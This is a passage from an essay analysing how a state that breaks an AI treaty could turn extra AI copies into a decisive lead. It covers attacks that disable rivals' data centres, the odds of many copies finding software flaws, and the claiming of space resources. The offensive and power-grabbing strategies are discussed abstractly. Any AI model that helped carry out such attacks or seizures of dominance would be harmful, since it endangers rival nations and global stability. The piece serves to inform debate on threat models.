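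Breaking into a network also does not come close to giving an attacker lasting control, because the victims can disconnect their machines, restore backups and retaliate. A defector might gain more by using an attack to extend its lead. If it could disable its rivals' data centres for four months, a seven-month lead would grow to eleven months, which is enough for the ten-month plan even if the rivals matched its number of copies as soon as they recovered. But the attack would also alert the rivals that something was wrong, and they might respond with force instead of trying to catch up.

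### When defenders have many copies too

Attacking 10,000 similar networks would take about $1.7 million at the median cost in AISI's test. If each attack took one copy, a party capped at one million copies could run all 10,000 attacks at once with 1% of its copies, so the defector's nine million extra copies are not much use for attacking more targets of this kind. A better model could matter far more, since GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on a network that its successors broke into every time.

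More copies would help most with flaws that are very hard to find. Suppose a country depends on software with 100 flaws, and each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding any given one. If the copies search independently, a million of them have about a 10% chance of finding at least one flaw, and ten million have a 63% chance. If the country has a million copies checking its software, they would probably find none, so an attacker with ten million could use whatever it found.

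If each copy instead had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a given flaw, the defenders' million copies would almost certainly find them all. An attacker with ten million copies would find the same flaws and could exploit only those the defenders had not yet fixed.

Defenders can reduce the attacker's advantage by sharing what they find, and they often have source code that the attacker lacks. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes NCSC head Richard Horne as saying that AI lets people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Linux kernel developers alone had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

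But finding a flaw is only part of defending against it. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can use AI more freely because they know at once whether an attack has worked. Defenders have no such clear signal, and they work on live systems, where a bad fix can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, explains that people therefore have to weigh each step and answer for it.

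If fixes need human approval, giving the defenders ten times as many copies may hardly shorten their response. An attack that takes 15 hours can succeed while a fix waits a week for approval, whether the treaty-breaker has one million copies or ten million. The defenders can do much of the slow work in advance, such as isolating critical systems and deciding who may shut them down in an emergency.

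### Claiming what nobody owns

Davidson describes a slower way to make a temporary lead decisive without attacking anyone. The leader could claim resources that nobody owns yet, such as those of the high seas and especially space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have vastly more energy than all other countries combined.

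A Forethought essay gives the example of a country that has reached 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Eventually it runs into the limits of what technology can do, and the others catch up. But if it has claimed 90% of the solar system's resources by then, it keeps its share even without a technological lead.

Davidson is unsure whether a leader could take more than its share of the new resources. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of them, particularly if the others understood that letting it take everything would leave them powerless. But he can also imagine that the leader reassures them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty, or that being first brings such an advantage that the winner takes nearly everything.

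Whether a modest lead would be decisive depends partly on how fast industry in space can grow. Suppose two equally capable parties build solar collectors that make more collectors, and one starts seven months before the other. If the collectors double every month, the first party has 128 times as many as the second, or more than 99% of the total. If they double once a year, it has only 1.5 times as many, or 60% of the total. These shares then stay the same until one of the parties runs out of room.

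With monthly doubling, a modest lead could become permanent without a war if the other party did nothing but build. But that party would have seven months to object, and it could see the first launches, which would have to leave from the ground. It could threaten the launch sites or demand a division of the resources before the collectors had spread very far. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty already forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it doesn't settle who may use the sun's energy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the allocation of these resources among the problems the world may have to solve much faster than its institutions usually work.
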